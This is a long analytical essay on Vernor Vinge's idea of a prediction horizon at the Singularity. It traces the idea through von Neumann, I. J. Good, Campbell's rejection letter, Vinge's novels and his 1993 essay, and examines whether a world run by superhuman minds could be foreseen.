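# Vinge's Prediction Horizon: Can We Foresee a World Run by Minds Greater Than Ours?

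## The claim and the words needed to state it

A prediction horizon is a point in the future past which humans cannot usefully foresee events. Vernor Vinge, who gave the idea its best-known form, placed that point at the creation of superhuman intelligence, meaning a mind, machine or otherwise, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Vinge wrote science-fiction novels and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000. He died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*.

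Vinge argued that humans have so far done all the inventing, and that progress has gone no faster than human thought allows. Once minds well beyond ours exist, he claimed, they will do the inventing, and they can invent a mind greater than their own. From then on the course of events will depend on ideas that no human has had, and people living before the change cannot work out what the world will be like after it. Vinge called this change the Singularity. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said that what followed would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus "would not be from us".

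Vinge's claim is about what would follow if superhuman intelligence existed, so someone who doubts that it ever will can still ask whether he was right. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely future barring catastrophe.

Other writers use "singularity" differently. *Models of singularity* (2011), a survey abstract, lists several meanings found in the literature, including accelerating technological change, technology that speeds its own improvement, a feedback loop in which smarter systems build smarter systems, and simply the emergence of superintelligence. It rightly lists the prediction horizon separately, because a person can accept any of the other meanings and reject that one. For example, an economist might expect superhuman machines within ten years and still expect to forecast their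 effect on wages fairly well.

### Four readings of "unknowable"

Vinge described what humans lose at the horizon in different ways over the years. In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". The column was where he first put the idea in print under this name, and it compared the change to the center of a black hole. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that made the idea famous, wrote of old rules thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye". In 2005 he called what lies beyond the horizon "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, used the phrase "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". These are four separate claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

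Events are unpredictable, in the strict sense, when we have no reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. A fair lottery draw is an example. A ticket buyer completely understands the drum and the numbered balls, can picture any result, and has plenty of time to watch the balls fall, but none of this helps in choosing the numbers.

Something is incomprehensible when a human could not understand it even after a patient explanation. Most people do not understand general relativity, but many of them could with enough teaching, so relativity does not count. Clear examples have to come from animals. A dog that goes to the vet every spring for a vaccination learns to expect the needle when the car takes a certain turn, and it remembers how the needle feels. The dog can predict the vaccination but cannot comprehend it, because nobody could ever teach it the idea of immunity.

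A person born without a sense of smell can study the chemistry of coffee's aroma and forecast which guests will remark on it when they come into the kitchen. Her understanding and forecasts are as good as anyone's, but she cannot imagine what it is like to smell coffee, and learning more chemistry will not help.

Something can happen too fast to follow and still be understandable. Nobody can follow a familiar film played at fifty times its normal speed, but the viewer knows how it ends, understands the plot, and can easily picture any scene. M. Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, uses "Singularity" in this sense, to mean a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". Under that description, each change could still be one that a human can understand.

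In practice the four readings are related. A forecaster who cannot understand a process loses one good way of predicting it, and one who cannot keep up has less time to try. But these are tendencies, and an argument for one reading needs further reasoning before it supports another. Vinge did not always supply that reasoning. Directly after the line about opera and the flatworm, he added that it makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". The definition alone does not establish this, since the woman who cannot smell coffee can still plan a breakfast. The flatworm cannot plan an opera because it fails on all four counts, and Vinge would need to argue that humans would stand to superhuman minds as flatworms stand to us.

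Much also depends on the kind of mind. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively better mind. A world run by minds that were only faster might change too quickly for any observer to keep up, but a patient human might still be able to follow everything in it, given a few decades to read the records.

### Degrees of prediction

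Prediction comes in degrees, so "Can we predict it?" has more than two possible answers. A forecaster who can't predict something to one degree may still be able to predict it to a lesser one.

The strongest kind of foresight is knowledge of the exact event. Astronomers can give the minute at which an eclipse will begin over a particular town. Knowledge of probabilities is weaker. An insurer cannot name the houses that will burn next year, but it knows roughly how many will, and its business relies on that knowledge. Knowledge only of what cannot happen is weaker still. An engineer who has no idea what engines people will use in 2150 can still be sure that none of them will put out more energy than it takes in. This is a limited forecast, but it holds for engines of every design, including those nobody has thought of.

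The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a case between these. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his account of a "singular point" on a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation determines which of two valleys an object rolls into. Maxwell wrote that prediction "becomes impossible" there, meaning exact prediction. Someone who drops a ball on the ridge cannot predict which valley it will reach, but knows that it will be one of the two.

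With Maxwell's ridge and the lottery, someone could list every possible outcome beforehand. Invention is harder to predict because the list itself is incomplete. Nobody in 1800 could have assigned a probability to the telephone network, because nobody had it on their list. Vinge's claim is mostly about this deeper kind of ignorance. The weakest degree of prediction, saying what is ruled out, matters so much to the argument over his claim because it doesn't require a list of what is possible.

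Ordinary forecasts also tend to lose reliability gradually. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper on how quickly AI might pass human ability, quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who says that when analysts project a series of measurements forward, uncertainty accumulates until, beyond some time frame, things become "too misty to compute any more". Extra computing power helps little, because reducing the uncertainty takes exponentially more of it. Lawrence was also describing a prediction horizon, but one that every forecaster already faces, at a distance that varies with the subject. Vinge's horizon differs because an event causes it. If Vinge was right, a forecast that would otherwise have been good for fifty years fails as soon as it has to extend past that event, even if the event is two years away.

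Forecasts differ in form as well as in strength. Armstrong and Sotala sorted published predictions about AI into types, and they distinguish predictions that name a date from "scenarios", which state only what will follow if certain conditions hold. One of their examples is the prediction that human-level AI, if it is easy to copy and cheap to run, will cause mass unemployment. A person can have good reasons for a forecast of this kind without any idea of when such a machine will arrive. Vinge was willing to give dates for the Singularity, but he distrusted conditional statements about life after it.

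The strength of Vinge's claim depends on which of his wordings is used. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said that the world after the Singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and later that it was "probably unknown from our perspective". The 2005 slides contain only the weaker wording "less" predictable "than before". A single well-founded forecast about a superhuman world, even a trivial one, would refute "intrinsically unknowable" taken literally. "Less predictable than before" is compatible with many such forecasts, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

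### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge named two predecessors, the mathematician John von Neumann and the statistician I. J. Good, and distinguished his idea from theirs. *FAI FAQ draft* explains three senses of "Singularity", taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that roughly correspond to the three men's ideas. Von Neumann's subject was accelerating change, Good's was the intelligence explosion, and Vinge's was the "event horizon", a barrier to foresight.

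Von Neumann's remark is known only secondhand. After he died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster and changing the way people live. This seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave the conversation only one sentence, directly after describing von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science, and did not make clear which of them supplied the phrase. The wording may not be exact either. In a letter of 30 December 1957 to J. Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the institute where von Neumann had worked, Ulam (1957) called his draft "written in haste" and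 "still uncorrected".

In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles toward no value, not even infinity; in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Ulam does not say whether he and von Neumann meant the term so strictly. But on the next page he borrows from the same branch of mathematics to describe how von Neumann forecast events. Von Neumann knew ancient history in minute detail, and he reasoned from it to the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. This method cannot extend a function to an essential singularity, though Ulam does not make that connection. Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct". Von Neumann also expected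 another calamity almost immediately after the war, which proved wrong, and Ulam suspected that he had taken too purely rational a view of what drives history.

Vinge thought that von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind, with technology growing ever more advanced under human control. For Vinge, superhumanity was the essence of the matter, and without it there would only be a glut of riches that people never properly absorb. In 2001 he allowed that the two ideas agreed on one point, that the situation would become unknowable. This reads too much into Ulam's sentence. Ulam made a fairly bold forecast that human affairs as we know them could not *continue*, but he wrote nothing about whether anyone could foresee what would replace them. Acceleration alone does not make the future unforeseeable, since models of accelerating growth can be used to make predictions. Sandberg (2009), in *An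 overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed mathematical models of runaway growth and found that even small increasing returns (each gain making the next one larger) generally produce radical growth in them.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so by definition an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any engineer. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one again, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His definition does not settle how large each later improvement would be or how long it would take.

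The paper contains a small prediction horizon of its own. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his theory of how brain cells form working groups would partly explain its behavior. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent designers would create them, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His horizon was therefore one generation later than Vinge's and applied only to engineering principles. He also expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way", as a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* collection shows, but he did not elaborate.

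Vinge wrote in 1993 that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good had called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge answered that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His criticism is mostly fair to Good's 1965 paper but too harsh on Good himself. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already said that the explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that in 1962 Good was writing about the unemployment and overpopulation that intelligent machines would bring.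 The 1965 paper opened by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a biographical note of 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between nations would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

These short passages show that Good thought the broad outcome of such a world could be forecast, though he never developed them into an account of how people would live or die in it. He named two possibilities in 1959, and by 1998 he had come to expect the worse one. In 1959 he said that the result would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

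## From a rejected story to a public claim, 1966 to 1992

Vinge reached the idea independently of Good. In his 2003 interview with Blaschke, he said he had discovered Good's paper later, and he traced his own thinking to the first story he sold in the United States, which was about increased intelligence. He ran into the problem while trying to invent a character smarter than himself.

### "Bookworm, Run!" and Campbell's letter

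Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, when he was a senior in high school, and *Analog* published it in March 1966. In an introduction to the story in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he explained that he had planned to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He called this intelligence amplification, as opposed to artificial intelligence, because the hardware would extend a mind that already existed. In the plot, scientists would try the amplifier on chimpanzees before they tried it on the human hero. Vinge's younger sister told him the idea sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee. He saw that she had a point, and the chimpanzee's story also had an obvious ending, so he wrote that one and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero" until he was famous.

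The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, has a computer link that gives him access to everything the United States government knows. He runs away through a maze of tunnels under northern Michigan, and facts come into his head whether he wants them or not. When he passes an army transport vehicle, he gets its maintenance manual. When he tries to recall a spoken pass code, he gets a mathematical paper on pass codes, and screams. Later he takes off in a light plane with the flying instructions in his mind, climbs too steeply and falls out of the sky.

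Norman has far more information than any human, but Vinge could write him because he has only a small boy's judgement. At the time, Vinge thought of memory as the retrieval of information, and an author can put retrieved information straight onto the page. A page from a maintenance manual is no harder to write when the character recalling it is a chimpanzee rather than a mechanic. A man with the same link who knew how to use all that information would have been much harder to write.

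Vinge never wrote the important story. He describes what happened in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* dates to 1987. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, quotes the passage. Vinge says that he "once tried something similar" to the missing sequel, and that the rejection letter from John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." He gives no date, but Campbell died in 1971.

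Other accounts say Campbell was responding to a proposal. The 2005 web page *YouCannotWriteThatStory* gives his reply as "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!" James Wallace Harris wrote on the blog Classics of Science Fiction in March 2025 that Vinge had proposed a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" and that Campbell turned it down. Vinge's version is the most credible because he received the letter. In his version, Campbell rejected an attempt at a similar story, and the words "this story" suggest that Campbell had a manuscript in front of him.

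Vinge quoted only the opening of the letter, so we can only guess at Campbell's reasons. *YouCannotWriteThatStory* suggests several. Campbell may have thought that nobody could describe superhuman thinking in terms humans could follow, or he may have known how badly a plot works when one character can do anything. Or perhaps he only meant that Vinge couldn't sell the story to him. As Harris points out, Campbell had already published *Slan*, A. E. van Vogt's novel about superhumans, and many similar stories. It is hard to believe that he thought them all impossible.

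Vinge thought the letter's lesson applied to the future as well as to fiction. He wrote that he had attempted "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers would face the same problem whenever they imagined intelligences greater than their own. When such intelligences actually came into existence, he believed, history would reach a place "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

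### The 1982 panel and the *Omni* column

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He had written fiction on the theme for years, but he told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that it occurred to him there that things would become very different very soon after anyone built a machine equal to a human. In a 2008 interview, David Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was at the conference, "already knew all this" and agreed with everything except the term.

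The idea reached a wider public in January 1983, when *Omni* printed Vinge's column of about 900 words. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) reproduces the page.

Much of the argument in the column concerns science fiction. Vinge wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. Twenty years later he explained to Blaschke that he liked stories about empires spread over many stars, but had come to expect superhuman intelligence long before any such empire. A realistic novelist who wanted starships would therefore have to describe a civilization that greater minds had already remade. To avoid this problem, he wrote in *Omni*, a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

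"Intelligible" covers two difficulties. An author may be unable to work out what superhuman minds would do, and an author who could work it out would still have to make human readers follow it and care about it. Vinge told Blaschke that he regretted the second difficulty too: "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". Only the first applies to forecasters, who don't have to hold readers' sympathy through a novel. So when Vinge says that writers can't set realistic stories beyond the Singularity, part of the evidence is about what makes a good novel and has no bearing on prediction.

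His descriptions of the barrier were already shifting. In 1983 he called the transition "impenetrable". In the 1987 collection he wrote that "new models must be applied", which allows that a new model might work. In "Singular Visionary", a 1995 *Wired* interview, he told Kevin Kelly that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In the same answer he called his vision "very narrow". It assumes only that people who can build machines as smart as humans will soon afterwards build smarter ones, or cause someone else to.

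### How Vinge wrote around the problem

In his fiction of the next ten years, Vinge mostly kept to the rule he had stated. *Marooned in Realtime*, which *Analog* serialized from May to August 1986, takes place in the far future, when its characters come out of stasis fields (enclosures in which no time passes) and find the Earth abandoned. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the Singularity, the novel implies that the Singularity happened while they were in stasis. The characters therefore still have ordinary human minds, and everyone who lived through the Singularity is gone, so Vinge can set a murder mystery after it without having to describe it.

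Vinge needed a more elaborate device for *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) because he wanted a galaxy full of civilizations, so he altered physics. In the novel, the laws of nature change with distance from the galaxy's center and determine how well anything can think, which divides the galaxy into four Zones of Thought. Intelligence cannot exist in the Unthinking Depths, at the core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where machines can have only limited intelligence and nothing travels faster than light. Further out is the Beyond, which allows fast starships and superhuman machines, and past that is the Transcend, where minds approach the godlike. Vinge told Blaschke that the Zones gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". He could move characters inward or outward to control how much intelligence the plot had to include.

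Superhuman minds still appear in the book, despite the Zones. In The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's summary, an artificial mind, or Power, wakes after five billion years and begins to destroy or absorb millions of civilizations, while the other characters race to find the one thing that can stop it. Readers can follow what the Power does and fear it without being told how it plans. Vinge had written an exceptionally intelligent heroine much earlier, in *Grimm's World* (1969). Tatja Grimm's "unprecedented" intelligence makes her a misfit, but she lives on a primitive planet, where a character can astonish everyone with an idea that the reader learned at school.

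The encyclopedia's Singularity entry gives examples of other writers who avoided the difficulty by setting their stories after the event, stopping before it, or telling the story through people the change left untouched. It counts "Bookworm, Run!" among these evasions because a chimpanzee stands in for the amplified human. Vinge's introduction suggests that this was luck. He chose the chimpanzee because his sister liked it, and he seems to have discovered the difficulty only when he tried the human version.

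### From the author to the forecaster

The reasoning that leads from Campbell's letter to a claim about the future has four steps:

1. To write the decisions of a character smarter than yourself, you have to find those decisions.
2. Anyone who could find them would be as smart as the character.
3. So no author can write such a character.
4. Anyone who describes a world run by superhuman minds must find their decisions too, so no forecaster can describe that world.

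Arbital gives a short form of the second step, using a chess program as its example: we can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if we could "we would be that smart ourselves". This leaves out how long it takes to find the answer, although it sounds almost true by definition. A character in a novel may have ten seconds to think of a way out of a locked room. A novelist who spends 1,000 working hours on the scene has 360,000 times as long, and can also look things up and ask a locksmith. If the character's mind resembles the author's but runs faster (Vinge's weak superhumanity), the extra time can make up the difference. It may not help with a mind that is better in kind, since there could be ideas the author would never reach, however long they worked.

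The phrase "as smart as the character" also suggests a general ability that an author doesn't need. Matching a character in every possible situation would require the character's whole mind, but a novel contains perhaps a few dozen important decisions. The author picks them, and so can start from the answer. Someone who multiplies 1,009 by 1,013 on paper gets 1,022,117, and can then write a scene in which a girl glances at that number and names its two factors. The multiplication takes about a minute, while finding the factors by hand, dividing by one prime number after another, would take 169 divisions. Writers of detective stories do much the same when they choose the murderer before inventing the clues. The trick fails when nobody knows the answer, so an author can't have a scientist explain a real cure for a disease that no one yet knows how to treat.

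Vinge himself also pointed out a way around the problem that doesn't depend on fiction technique. His original hero was an amplified human. In the 2008 interview with David Orban, he said he might be right that smarter beings are beyond our understanding, but that this may be "a moot point" if we become smarter ourselves along the way. The argument about authors applies only if their minds stay as they are.

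An author who can neither find an answer nor work backwards from one can still say that the character found it and show what happens next. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), the oldest well-known novel about superhuman intelligence, depends heavily on this technique. Its subject is Victor Stott, a boy with an enormous head and an ordinary body. In the chapter reprinted in *The Hampdenshire Wonder (9)*, Victor enters a library, and Beresford doesn't narrate the boy's thoughts. One of the men with him sulks behind, while Victor toddles forward, "unabashed", and stops on the threshold to take in the room with a single stare. The reader learns how clever Victor is mainly from his effect on the adults around him.

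In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work* (2025), an introduction to a new edition of Beresford's novel, the short-story writer Ted Chiang asks why nobody had written such a book before. People had long ranked humans on a ladder between animals and angels, but they did not expect anything to climb it. In excerpts on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Chiang suggests that the popular idea of evolution as a line of progress changed this. People could now imagine the line continuing past humanity to a being that was more than human but not supernatural. Francis Galton and Alfred Binet then got people used to treating intelligence as something to measure.

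Chiang's reading of the novel's ending also shows a limit of Beresford's method. After Victor's downfall, an older man named Challis says he concluded from a conversation with the boy that human pleasure in thinking depends on ignorance, and that "when all is known there is quiescence, nothingness". The idea terrifies Challis but not Chiang, who doubts that any scientist believes it. Readers can accept that Victor's mind is great as long as Beresford describes only its effects. But when Beresford has to state some of Victor's wisdom, he can supply only an idea of his own, which a reader a century later can find wrong.

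Harris thinks the prohibition is "silly". He argues that an author who has never met a superhuman should be able to write about one, since Campbell's magazine printed stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. These examples support his conclusion less than he suggests, because an author can make a rocket fly in a story without explaining the engineering, but has to decide what a character says and chooses.

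Harris's examples also support this. The altered people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* need less sleep, so they have more time to learn and work. Charlie Gordon, the janitor in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* whose intelligence an operation raises, learns languages and becomes a very productive scholar. Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) calls the result "a near-superhuman intellect", and "near" is accurate, since Harris says Charlie reaches the top of the existing human range. Harris believes authors need to imagine only "slight enhancements". That may well be enough for good fiction, but none of these characters is a superhuman intelligence in the sense that matters to Vinge. Arthur C. Clarke's new humans are far beyond us, and Harris finds them "almost impossible to imagine".

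HILOBROW's *Semiopunk (3)* (2023) traces a line of novels and stories with superhuman characters, from Beresford through *Flowers for Algernon* to Chiang's "Understand" of 1991. Since people can write readable stories with such characters, the third step is false if it denies this. It is more plausible if it means that nobody can fully write out the thinking of a mind better in kind than their own.

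Most of the techniques that let novelists write superintelligent characters do not help forecasters. A novelist can choose the problem, decide that the solution works and stop there, because no later event can prove a novel wrong. Vinge could decide that his Power absorbs civilizations, but someone who predicts that a real superhuman machine will do so needs a reason. The long history of superintelligent characters is therefore no evidence that anyone can foresee a superintelligent world.

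The failures of novelists don't show that forecasters will fail either, because a forecaster usually needs to know much less. The owner of a small grocery who hears that a supermarket will open across the road can't write the conversation in which its managers set their prices, and might not follow it if she heard it, but she can still expect to lose customers. She needs to predict only the broad outcome, which can be the same for many different decisions. The fourth step assumes that a description of the world must be built up from the decisions of the minds that run it, which is untrue of many useful descriptions.

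Chiang marks the same boundary, although he misdates Vinge's term to 1993. He writes that superintelligence as a purely fictional idea limits the stories people can tell about it, but that someone who imagines it as real comes to "an end to human narratives altogether". He does not share the attitude he is describing. He told Perrigo, in *Ted Chiang*, a profile for *TIME*, that a computer that makes itself smarter is a really interesting story idea, but that it is "just jarring" to hear people discuss it as something that is going to happen. He doubts that such machines will come, which leaves open what anyone could foresee if they did.

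Unlike someone forecasting a superhuman world, the grocer knows what supermarkets want and has seen what happened to other grocers. Harris remarks that even dogs understand a good deal about people in their own way, but a dog learns this by living with its owner. A forecaster who writes before any superhuman mind exists has no experience of one and no earlier cases to go by. A forecast of the broad outcome would have to rest on something else, such as knowledge of what the new minds want or of limits that no mind can get past.

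## The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge first argued for the prediction horizon at length in a paper for VISION-21, a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), gives its subject as the science and technology that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He admitted that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

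### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and far cleverer than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

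Vinge counted the variety of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason to expect it. This reason is weaker than it looks, because he also said that the first three routes (AI, computer networks and human-computer interfaces) depend largely on better hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would hold up all three. He grouped networks and interfaces together as intelligence amplification and thought them probably an easier road than AI, since they build on a human mind that already works. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

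Vinge next wrote that if people can make a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can make a better one soon afterwards. He gave no separate argument for this, but Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, which he quoted a little later, applies here.

### Testing ideas faster

The essay's central argument concerns how fast different creatures can test ideas. Vinge wrote that animals adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator". When the climate cools, hares evolve thicker coats only as thin-coated ones die over many generations. A person who expects a cold winter can buy a coat in October. Vinge estimated that running such "what if" experiments in their heads lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines could run the experiments much faster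 still. He concluded that the world would then enter a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

Vinge gave no source for "thousands of times". *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, a study comparing archaeological and biological rates of change, supports the direction of his claim. Both kinds of change look faster when researchers measure them over shorter periods, which makes recent cultural change seem faster than it was. Culture still changes significantly faster than biology once the comparison allows for this. But the study measures how fast cultures change, not how fast a person solves problems in her head, so it cannot confirm Vinge's figure.

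The step from humans to machines is less secure. Someone who has never heard of ice cannot foresee a frozen road, however quickly she thinks. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but from its perspective the observations arrive more slowly. Hutter suspects that limited information limits what any mind can do. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a chemist may still have to wait all night for a flask to cool, so progress need not speed up as much as thought does.

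Vinge compares the step from animals to humans with the step from humans to greater minds, but his comparison leaves out a difference. Animals failed to foresee human history because they make no forecasts about centuries at all. Humans do make such forecasts, though often badly, and can reason about minds that do not exist yet. Humans are therefore in a different position from the animals, even if the gap in speed is just as large. Vinge relies on an analogy here instead of an argument. The passage gives good support to the reading of "unknowable" as "too fast to follow", but much less to the other readings.

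Vinge went further and wrote that at this point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly changed version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, has "our old models". The added word makes the sentence easier to defend, because a forecast based on how long human engineers take to design a chip will fail once the engineers are no longer human. But this kind of unpredictability affects only the models that depend on human designers, and it leaves open whether someone could build a better model.

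### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity while explaining why he doubted that people could keep superhuman machines safe, whether by confining them or by building rules into them. The weakly superhuman mind in his example thinks a million times faster than the people around it, so it experiences more than 2,700 years in a day of outside time. Vinge expected such a mind to "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time. He did not say why, but later in the essay he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, an age this mind would reach within a day or two of outside time.

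Vinge admitted that strong superhumanity is harder to describe, and he illustrated it with a dog whose mind has been sped up enormously. He asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times its normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours, and it would presumably learn a great deal about smells without coming to understand fractions.

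The dog example makes it very plausible that extra time does not erase some differences between minds. Hutter agrees that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster, "even if we cannot pinpoint exactly why". But the example cannot show that any mind stands above humans as humans stand above dogs. Vinge assumed this, and Hutter supports it with the modest reason that he knows of no good argument for placing humans near the top of the scale of intelligence.

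The dog example also raises a problem for Vinge's own argument. He predicted a new regime because machines would test ideas faster, but speed alone produces only weak superhumanity. He addressed this in a bracketed remark, saying that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before running it fast. *Whole Earth Review* printed the example without this remark. A dog could never redesign its own brain, however long it lived, but a human-level mind with 2,700 years of working time a day might learn to redesign its own. Speed could then lead to strong superhumanity, provided that a human-level mind is capable of finding a better design, but Vinge did not argue that it is.

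Other speakers at the symposium disagreed about whether the distinction between faster and smarter minds is real. NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the published proceedings, includes a transcript of a panel discussion in which the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked why machines would become smarter than people and not just faster. Moravec thought that faster was smarter, because everyone has limited time to spend on a problem and a faster mind can take on bigger ones. Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality, added that people already measure intelligence by speed. Landis replied that discovering relativity would still have been an impressive achievement if it had taken Einstein fifty years. "He came up with it faster than anybody else," Krueger answered. Krueger had a point, but Einstein's rivals also had human minds. Speed decides who finds an idea first only among those able to find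 it, and a dog could not discover relativity.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the dog example to argue against the Singularity itself. He argued that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, so faster computers need not become more intelligent. Walsh still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but he disputed the idea that they would improve themselves exponentially. His argument works against anyone who relies on processor speed alone. It does little to weaken the idea of strong superhumanity, which Vinge introduced to make the same point about speed.

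*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, points out that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would score higher. This is true, but a dog would fail even an untimed test. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives two better answers. A machine might represent knowledge in more powerful ways than a human can, which is a difference in quality. Or engineers might copy a human brain into a computer and speed it up, so the fast mind would start out as a person. The second answer avoids the problem of the dog, but it supports only weak superhumanity.

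Researchers can now study a version of the question in language models, which often do better when they write out more reasoning before they answer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a smaller model that reasons for longer can beat a larger one, most plausibly on hard problems whose answers are easy to check. On open-ended tasks, the better underlying model may have the advantage. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a simplified setting, finds that extra reasoning can make results worse if the training data did not sufficiently cover the skills a task needs. Extra thinking time thus makes up for a weaker model on some tasks but not others. If the same is true of minds in general, the line between weak and strong superhumanity will depend on the kind of problem.

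If the new minds were only faster, Hutter suggests, outsiders could record their society and study it in slow motion, though they would fall steadily further behind. Someone who spent thirty years watching the life of a mind a thousand times faster than hers would cover about eleven days of outside time, or sixteen minutes if the mind were a million times faster. Even if she understood everything she saw, she would know almost nothing about the present. Eventually, Hutter thinks, the recording equipment would fail to keep up, and outsiders could monitor only coarse statistical properties. Vinge needed strong superhumanity to argue for any further limit on what outsiders could know, and he wrote that our "best guesses" about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about it.

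### Minds that copy and merge

Vinge began his account of strong superhumanity with a person who gets to live forever. To avoid becoming a repeating tape loop, that person's mind has to grow, and Vinge doubted that a mind that had grown enough could have any fellow feeling for the soul it used to be. In the 1995 *Wired* interview with Kelly, he compared the original self to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub fairly strongly blue, and some colour remains when the tub is emptied into a swimming pool, but in the end it is like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic. He said that a creature a billion times bigger than you would resemble you about as much as you resemble the zygote you grew from, and that this began to sound to him like death. When Kelly said that it sounded like birth, Vinge agreed but added that it would still be "the end of Kevin Kelly".

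Vinge also expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought a world of such minds would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas depend on minds being separate and unchanging, with only limited communication between them. If Anna lends Ben money and a week later the two merge into one mind, there is no longer a separate borrower and lender, so a rule about repaying loans cannot apply.

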